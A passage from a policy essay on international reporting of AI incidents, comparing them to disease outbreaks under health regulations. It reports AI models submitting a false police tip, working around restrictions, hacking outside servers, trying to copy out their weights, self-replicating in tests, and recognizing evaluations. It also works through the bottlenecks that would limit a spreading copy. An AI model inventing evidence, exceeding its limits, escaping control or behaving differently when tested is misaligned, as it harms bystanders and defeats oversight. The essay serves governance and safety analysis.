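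To measure permanent harm, the assessor estimates D, the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1. The assessor estimates D separately for stopping the system, regaining control of it, repairing it, and restoring the society around it. If someone has corrupted a model's training data, D might be near 0 for stopping the model but near 1 for repairing it, because only a prohibitively expensive retraining would help. At first the assessor uses the highest value that fits the evidence, to avoid dismissing an incident early and losing the chance to act.

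### How the criteria performed

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented incidents and on variations of each.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored hacking with Claude Code; mass sexualized deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian propaganda in training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database with about 1.5 million access tokens; an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code |
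| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed; Israeli military targeting; a school shooting by a user whose violent chats OpenAI had flagged |

The results are less orderly than the flowchart suggests. The team discarded the military case, probably the most severe of the ten, as out of scope, even though the framework excludes no field. They also give two accounts of the deepfakes. In one, the combined harm crossed the severity threshold. In the other, no category of harm reached level 4, and the case escalated because it crossed borders.

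The same team wrote the criteria and judged the results, without a separate panel of experts like the one that let researchers estimate the accuracy of Annex 2. Ten cases is also a very small sample. The exercise was still useful for finding where the criteria fail, which was its main purpose.

Some AI harms are continuous. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 500,000 people, showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Because users live all over the world and the harm does not stop, the sixth criterion would trigger a permanent alert. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* suggests agreeing on a baseline and escalating when the rate rises well above it. Banks monitor fraud in a similar way.

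### A 24-hour duty for companies

Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, deals with the step before any of this, when a company tells its own government. The proposal works as follows:

1. Before releasing an advanced model, the company writes a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model poses no unacceptable danger.
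2. Any event that weakens a claim in that case counts as an incident.
3. The company tells a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident.
4. The agency coordinates any emergency response and investigates the cause. It can then order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

If a company had claimed that its model could not help a non-expert attack the power grid, and then found the model giving someone instructions for attacking a substation, it would have to report this even if the power stayed on. American nuclear plants already work under such rules. In 2024, one operator had to report that a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

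The main advantage is that the company does much of the thinking in advance. An engineer on duty at night compares an event with a written claim, which should be easier than deciding whether the event is "serious" or "unusual". But a company can reduce its reporting by claiming less. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case and require broad claims, such as a claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would prevent this, but the engineer would again have to judge what is unacceptable.

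### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report. California's SB 53 sets its own deadlines.

| Rule | Event | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days |
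| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | Same | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | Same | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Same | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

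SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth kind, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

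Outside the European Union, none of these rules requires one government to warn another. In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The channel could matter a great deal in a crisis, but a third country would depend on one of the two governments to pass the warning on.

### Who would declare an emergency

Gomez and colleagues leave open which institution would apply their criteria. The obvious model is WHO's Director-General, who needs no government's agreement to declare an international health emergency. That arrangement would be hard to repeat for AI because the affected governments would often be the United States or China, where the leading developers are, and the United States has just left WHO.

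States could more realistically start by agreeing that the three immediate triggers send an automatic warning to every member. Nobody would have to accuse a powerful government of hosting an emergency. An official with an expert panel could handle less clear cases. The separate "alert" outcome would also provide the intermediate level that WHO's COVID-19 committee wanted in January 2020.

A declaration would have to lead quickly to practical steps. Cloud companies might search for copies of a model and switch them off, software firms might fix the flaws it exploited, and other developers might check their own systems for the same behaviour. Ortega's agency could order developers to make these checks, but an international office, like WHO, could probably only recommend them.

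### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, was inventing and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages in an automated test. One was a Philadelphia police page for submitting tips about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it might have seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the site contained no description. Its instructions prohibited several risky actions but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

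Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the submission, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

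Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report describes four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some cases involved American government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and briefed the White House.

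A simple adaptation of the Annex 2 test would keep its four questions and its rule that two "yes" answers require notification. It gives different results for the tip alone and for the whole report:

| Question | The tip alone, in July | All four behaviours, in October |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | No, the police never saw it | Probably not |
| Is it unusual or unexpected? | Yes, the model invented evidence about a murder | Yes |
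| Could it spread or recur in other countries? | Unclear, since a message cannot spread but the model has users worldwide | Yes, other sites are open to the same behaviour |
| Could it lead to restrictions on the model? | No sign of it | Plausibly, since critics were already calling for regulation |

Given the July facts, Anthropic would at most have to consult the authorities, as a state does under Article 8. Given the October facts, it would have to notify them within 24 hours of finishing its assessment.

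Under the April 2026 criteria, an assessor would discard the tip on its own. AI clearly caused it and the system is in scope, but none of the immediate triggers applies, because Anthropic could stop the model. The harm was slight, stayed in one country and is reversible. The tip does not count as a serious near miss either, because even if it had reached a detective, the result would hardly have been a level 4 disaster.

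That result could change if an assessor treated the tip and that summer's break-ins as one behaviour. If the assessor also confirmed harm in two countries, the sixth criterion would require escalation. The grouping is doubtful, though, because Anthropic describes most of its cases as the model working around a restriction instead of stopping, whereas no instruction had barred the model from submitting the form.

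A detection target would have shortened the 81-day delay more than a notification deadline, which would have had little effect because it starts only after someone has noticed the event. Had Anthropic met the 7-1-7 target for outbreaks, it would have found the tip by 25 July and reported it by 26 July, 73 days earlier than it did. Neither the deadline nor the target would make anyone tell the police department, the victim here. That would require a separate duty in national law, like the one in Europe to warn people when a leak of their personal data puts them at high risk.

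### The same tip from a copy nobody controls

Suppose that the model had first copied its weights to a rented server abroad and sent the tip from there, and that Anthropic could not shut the copy down. This goes well beyond what happened. Anthropic found that each of the more serious hacking incidents it disclosed over the summer involved a single instance of Claude, which did not coordinate with other agents or hide its actions. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the American security institute IST, places three of that summer's incidents at level 2 of IST's scale for loss of control.

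The tip would be just as harmless as before, but nearly every rule would treat the incident differently. (The last two rows assume that the model is large enough for the law to cover it.)

| Rule | The tip as it happened | The tip from an uncontrolled copy |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Annex 2 test | Consult at most | Notify within 24 hours, since the event is unusual and could spread |
| April 2026 criteria | Discard | Escalate at once |
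| Ortega's proposal | Probably no report | Report within 24 hours if the security case claimed that the developer would keep control |
| EU code | No report | First report within 5 days |
| SB 53 | No report | No report until someone dies or is injured, unless the model deceived Anthropic in a way that shows a higher catastrophic risk |

Unlike the others, California's law could leave a company with no duty to tell the state even if it knew that a copy of its model was running outside its control. Anthropic would also have difficulty learning of any injury. The EU code's five-day deadline is better, but a copy can move to many other servers in that time.

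### Whose territory counts

Under the Regulations, the state where an event happens must report it. A model developed in California might escape, run on a server in Finland and defraud a hospital in Brazil. Each government would see only part of this, and Brazil's government, which would see the harm, may have no power over the server.

The developer's home state should have the first duty to notify, because the developer is likely to know earliest and its government can compel it to hand over records. The state that hosts the data centre can cut the power, so it should have a duty to act on a warning and report what it finds. The victim's state should be free to report without waiting for the other two.

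This leaves incidents in which nobody knows the developer. When an AI agent attacked the software maintainer in February 2026, nobody had identified its operator or the underlying model. A fallback like Article 9, the duty to report dangers seen abroad, would help. Some incidents would then produce three reports, but that is a minor problem compared with each government assuming that another has reported, which could easily have happened with the *Hondius*.

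### Whether companies should report directly

WHO receives official notifications only from states, so a ministry can delay one. Companies could avoid this delay by reporting directly to an international office. But a first report may describe an unfixed software flaw or a weakness in a government network, and few governments would let a company send that abroad before they had seen it.

As a workable compromise, the company could have 24 hours to tell a national office, which would then have another 24 hours to notify the international one. For the three immediate triggers, the company could also send the international office a warning without technical details when it tells the national office. A government could still delay the full report, but it could not hide that something had happened. The international office should also accept reports from employees and outside researchers, and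 check them with the state concerned.

Companies would need to report patterns of behaviour rather than single actions. If a developer ran a million automated tasks a day and one in 100,000 included an unauthorized action, reporting each case separately would produce 3,650 reports a year from that company alone, compared with the 472 events that WHO assessed in 2025. Anthropic's grouping of its cases into four kinds is a sensible model, as long as companies still report a case individually when it meets a trigger for immediate reporting.

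### Models used only inside a company

Ortega's proposal covers only models released to the public, although he notes that developers could write security cases for internal use too. The events of 2026 make that limit hard to defend, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test and the false tip also came from a test. Haiku 4.5 was already on public sale by then, but withholding it from sale would not have made the outside world any safer.

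A company may also keep its most capable models for its own use. If duties began at release, the most dangerous systems would then be exempt.

SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A better rule would require developers to report incidents once a model passes a set level of capability or can act on outside systems, whether or not anyone can buy access to it. Similarly, under the Regulations, a leak inside a laboratory can be an event before anyone falls ill.

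### Protecting those who report

The Philadelphia police had not noticed the tip and might never have noticed it. Anthropic told them about it anyway and drew headlines and an official rebuke, so other companies may conclude that it is safer to stay silent.

The earlier calculation for governments also applies to companies, except that companies get little help in return for reporting. Suppose reporting a problem costs a company $100 million in lost business, and being caught not reporting it costs $200 million. Reporting then pays only if the chance of being caught is above 50%. If confidential handling cuts the cost of reporting to $40 million, reporting pays if that chance is above 20%.

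Confidentiality should therefore cover the first report to the authorities but not the warning to victims. The law could also bar regulators from using that report as evidence for a fine, as aviation rules protect what pilots tell investigators, while still letting victims sue over actual harm. Penalties for companies, like those for states, should fall mainly on those that fail to report an incident before others expose it.

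Ortega's plan also lets the agency order all relevant developers to fix a weakness, so the company that reports it isn't the only one paying for new safeguards. Employees need protection too, since an engineer who sees a problem may have to report it over a manager's objection. Li Wenliang had no such protection in Wuhan, where police reprimanded him for warning fellow doctors about the outbreak.

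## Where the comparison between AI and a pathogen breaks down

### How each one adapts

A virus changes because it makes errors when it copies itself, and the altered copies that spread best become more common. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that when an AI system copies its weights file without errors, the copies are identical and therefore cannot evolve.

Hintze also tested small language models that reproduce less exactly, by writing a program that trains their offspring. These models can evolve in principle, since one model passed a harmless error to all 20 of its offspring. But in the simplest version, 17 of 60 offspring carried errors, all of them fatal. Hintze considers it technically and economically infeasible, for now, for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring.

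Copies of an AI system are exact, so a weakness in one exists in all of them, which helps the people who have to respond. A virus can take a new form that makes an existing vaccine or test less useful. However, an AI system can change its behaviour without changing its weights. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect that a self-copying model could work out how to run on unfamiliar devices, which ordinary malicious software cannot do. In their tests, small models passed on what worked by leaving notes for later copies of themselves, which a virus cannot do. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that success at one setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

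The comparison with a pathogen is weakest where the health regime relies on published advice. WHO publishes its temporary recommendations, which a virus cannot read. An AI system with internet access could read a public notice about which flaw defenders were fixing and switch to exploiting a different one. An international office for AI would therefore have to send some of its advice privately to the companies and governments that need it, and would lose some of the public pressure that open recommendations create.

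### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 conversations and tasks came from tests and which came from real users. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random example of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored higher than that company's older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied also separate tests from real use internally.

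A model that recognizes a test may still behave normally. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models said they were being tested, but this had little effect on their behavior. Another study found that recognizing a test and acting on that knowledge are separate abilities. Even so, according to a 2026 Anthropic document, an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developer intended, because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

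Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 10% of real tasks, recognizes 80% of tests, and never takes the action in a test it recognizes. Testers would see the action in only 2% of tests. They could correct for this if they knew how often the model recognized a test and changed its behaviour, but that is hard to measure.

With a disease, a different test can catch what the first one misses, as happened in Ituri. Two unrelated tests that each miss half of the dangerous cases will together miss a quarter. But if an AI model recognizes both as tests, the second may add nothing, leaving half of the cases undetected. More testing therefore helps less with AI than with disease, which weakens the parts of the regime that rely on laboratories: core capacities and the assessment of an event.

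Tests will also raise some false alarms. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a test because it thinks the consequences are not real. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study that offers a partial remedy. Researchers adjusted a model's internal activity, which made it behave in tests as it did with real users. But an outside inspector could do this only if the developer granted access to the model's internals.

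Whether a model believes it is being tested matters much less for a duty to report events outside the test environment. When a model breaks into a company's servers, the company has the damaged system and its own records as evidence, whatever the model believed.

### Whether AI systems can copy themselves

AI models can copy themselves in laboratories, but in 2025 the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication. The models managed many of the component tasks but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running for long. *SOCK* (September 2025), a benchmark, also found significant obstacles to lasting replication. The success rate in the institute's tests nevertheless rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. These tests cover the components separately, so a perfect score would not guarantee that a model could complete the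 whole process.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026), from Palisade Research, reports tests in which AI models tried to break into a machine and set up a working model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. These figures leave out runs in which the model refused, and both models installed a smaller open model because they had no access to their own weights. An open model that needs only one data-centre chip installed a copy of itself in 33% of attempts. In one run it spread from a first machine to three others, across three continents, in under three hours and with no human help after the first instruction.

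The October tests at Anthropic concerned cheaper hardware. GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but not all of them in sequence. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

Both sets of tests made the task easy. Researchers told the models to spread, and Palisade's machines each had a simple weakness and no real defences. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the machines in Anthropic's test did not require a password, and Nolan quotes him as saying the experiment "was engineered to succeed". These easy conditions are a good reason to doubt that the success rates would hold on the open internet, but a weaker reason to doubt the trend, since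 older models failed Palisade's tests under the same conditions.

A copy also has to survive once people look for it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have made it highly robust. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR judged that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months, so the finding is already dated.

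There is less evidence that models try to copy themselves unprompted. Air and colleagues describe one contrived experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents about plans to retrain it for harmful requests, and then tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials. The UK institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests.

Nobody has confirmed self-sustaining spread of an AI model in the real world. In June, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) could not check the detection methods in *Signals in the Noise* against a real loss of control because there was no confirmed case. Published accounts of that summer's break-ins do not describe copies of a model moving from machine to machine.

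Companies have relaxed their own thresholds for autonomous replication even as AI systems have become better at it. Anthropic's safety policy once listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, and OpenAI's tracked it as a risk that could hold up a release. According to Air and colleagues, neither policy now treats it that way. An international system that relied on companies' own thresholds to decide what to report could miss the development that most resembles an outbreak.

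### How much a day's delay costs

If a threat doubles every d hours or days, a reporting delay of t multiplies it by:

growth = 2^(t/d)

The table applies this to the time limits in the Regulations, which are 24 hours for notification alone and 72 hours with assessment included.

| Doubling time | Growth in 24 hours | Growth in 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.05 times | 1.16 times |
| 3 days | 1.26 times | 2 times |
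| 1 hour (hypothetical) | 16.8 million times | About 5 × 10²¹ times |

A day's delay is tolerable for a disease but looks hopeless for a hypothetical AI system whose copies double in number every hour. The one-hour figure comes from Palisade's finding that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. No such system could keep up that rate, because every copy would have to make another copy every hour without failing.

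Failures slow the growth a great deal. Suppose each copy makes one attempt an hour and has an unlimited supply of targets:

| Share of attempts that succeed | Doubling time | Growth in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 hour | 16.8 million times |
| 81% | 1.2 hours | 1.5 million times |
| 33% | 2.4 hours | About 940 times |
| 6% | 12 hours | 4 times |

Palisade's tests produced the three lower rates. Its largest open model achieved the 6% rate when it had to launch the next round itself.

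Available computing power limits how many copies of an AI system can run. A capable model needs a machine with suitable chips, and few machines connected to the internet have them. If 10,000 such machines (a hypothetical number) were reachable and poorly defended, a system starting from one copy and doubling every hour would fill them all in a little over 13 hours. Without that limit, it would reach 16.8 million copies after a day.

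Money limits a system that rents machines instead of breaking into them. Air and colleagues put the price of a suitable machine at $1–2 an hour. At $1.50 an hour, a system that started with $100,000 and one machine, and doubled its machines every hour, would run out of money after about 16 hours, with about 33,000 machines running. It would also have to open accounts with companies that check their customers' identities.

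Access to new machines is probably the hardest limit on an AI's spread. Palisade's researchers gave the models a known target, and they think finding machines that are both reachable and vulnerable would be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. If each copy needed a day to find its next target, the number of copies would roughly double during a 24-hour delay.

In the fast case, the copies would have filled every available machine before a 24-hour deadline expired, so an on-time report would only shorten the period in which they did harm. Someone would have to report and act within 20 minutes to hold growth to 26%, as a one-day deadline does for a threat that doubles every three days. No ministry works that fast, so cloud companies would need permission in advance to isolate machines automatically, and an international official could not sensibly spend 48 hours seeking a government's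 agreement.

Zhou and Freeman expect a model to spread much more slowly across cheap household devices, with a doubling time of days. The deadlines in the Regulations suit that case fairly well. As in Ituri, detecting the problem would take longer than reporting it. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organizations to detect an intruder. A threat that doubles every three days grows tenfold in that time.

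### Tracing and recalling a model

Unlike a virus, an AI model has a developer that officials can contact, and a developer that keeps logs can review everything its model did. Pixel Envy's *Fuck Everything, Says Anthropic, We Have Three Models Hacking Infrastructure* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three incidents of unauthorized access to outside organizations. No health service could re-examine its past patients so thoroughly. Such records would also make investigating the cause of an AI incident much easier than searching for the origin of COVID-19.

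A developer can also withdraw a closed model, whose weights it keeps private, by no longer running it. The largest models have to run in data centres, which makes them easier to monitor and shut down. Hintze thinks the size and cost of a current large model would make covert spread easy to detect. Palisade's researchers are less confident, because large file transfers and busy chips are normal in any data centre that does AI work. Both views may be right, because spread that would be easy to detect could still go unnoticed if nobody is responsible for looking for it.

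Bollinger and colleagues suggest watching the small number of cloud companies that the most capable models have to run on. They rate the chance of spotting unexpected replication as low from public information but high if regulators could see private data. Detecting replication may therefore require the power to get logs from companies, which the Regulations never needed.

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can keep a copy, run it on their own machine and retrain it to remove its safety training, and the developer has no record of what they do with it. Open-weight models also soon catch up with closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that recent open models, including GLM-5.2, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

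Recalling a dangerous closed model may therefore gain only about half a year before a similar open model exists, which nobody can recall. Like a travel ban during an outbreak, a recall is worth imposing if people use the delay. Software companies could fix the flaws the model had found, and device makers could stop selling products that need no password. Once similar open models are spreading, the useful measures are the standard public health ones of finding cases, isolating them and protecting whoever is still exposed.

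### Profit, military advantage and secrecy

Many governments would badly want to keep a powerful AI model for the tax revenue or military advantage it provides, whereas no government wants to keep Ebola. Switching off a model also stops everything its customers use it for.

In the earlier example, where restrictions cost $500 million, reporting paid only if the chance of exposure was above 67%. Now suppose reporting also means losing some of the model's value, because other states demand a shutdown or learn how the model works.

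| Value at risk | Reporting pays above this chance of exposure, if only reporting loses the value | The same, if exposure loses it too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% |
| $100 million | 83% | 71% |
| $200 million | 100% | 75% |

If only governments that report stand to lose the model's $200 million value, reporting never pays. If governments exposed by others lose it too, reporting still pays at 75%. States would therefore have to treat an exposed model at least as strictly as a reported one. Help is also a weaker reward for AI, because the governments that host leading developers rarely need foreign experts the way Congo needed laboratories and vaccines.

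METR's assessment shows that even companies that participate willingly can keep information secret. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, which is more than most governments have obtained. But until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without public notice, and each company could remove private details. METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its findings, and that it needs good relations with the companies.

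*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology. One of them, on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. This suggests that governments would be more reluctant to provide the follow-up reports required by Article 6 than the first notification. A government may be willing to warn others that a model is out of control long before it is willing to explain how the model works.

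### Where the danger can start

A new disease can appear in any country, but the most capable AI models come from a small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China. Good monitoring at a dozen companies might cover most of the danger at its source, and it would cost far less than putting a laboratory in every province of every country.

AI development is concentrated in a few countries, which makes it harder to trade warnings for restraint. A government that restrains itself when a neighbour reports an outbreak may need the same restraint from that neighbour next year. With AI, most governments expect only to be harmed, so they have little to offer in return for a warning, and the few that would have to give warnings can refuse. One work in Hatz's review attributes the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, to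 Soviet fears that it would lock in American dominance. The same work argues that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers saw limits as being in their interest.

Open models weaken the advantage of having few sources to watch. An open model from Google or Z.ai can run wherever someone downloads it, and Palisade's copies ran on machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. If small models become able to spread across cheap television boxes, countries with many insecure devices and few security specialists will be in much the same position as countries with few laboratories. They would also need core capacities, and probably foreign money to build them.

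### What survives of the comparison

Hatz found that writers compare AI to nuclear technology partly to learn which policies would not work for AI, and that they often learn from the differences between the two fields. The comparison with a pathogen can be useful in the same way, because it shows that public advice and long consultations with governments suit viruses better than AI systems.

A stronger defence of the comparison is that states and institutions can meet the main duties in the Regulations without knowing what the agent wants. A hospital can report that an AI system wiped its records without knowing whether the system was pursuing its own goal, malfunctioning or obeying a criminal. This matters more for AI than for disease, because a model's aims are hard to establish when it may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

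The Regulations also deal with opponents who can plan, since people preparing a deliberate release may choose a pathogen that doctors will not recognize. Unofficial reports can expose an outbreak that a government is hiding, and reports from victims could similarly expose a model that behaves well in its developer's tests and badly elsewhere. When several unrelated companies have reported break-ins, officials should give little weight to a model's clean test result, just as the deaths in Ituri were a reason to doubt the negative Ebola tests.

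The comparison is strongest for a small open model that spreads across many cheap devices. Such a model could start spreading anywhere and double every few days, and no developer could switch it off. The comparison is weakest for a closed model in its developer's data centre, where one company holds the logs and can shut the model down. National rules for a known operator, like those for nuclear plants, suit that case better, provided they add a duty to warn other countries. The break-ins of 2026 were of this second kind, since they came from closed models that developers or their partners were testing. So far, only the case least like an epidemic has occurred.
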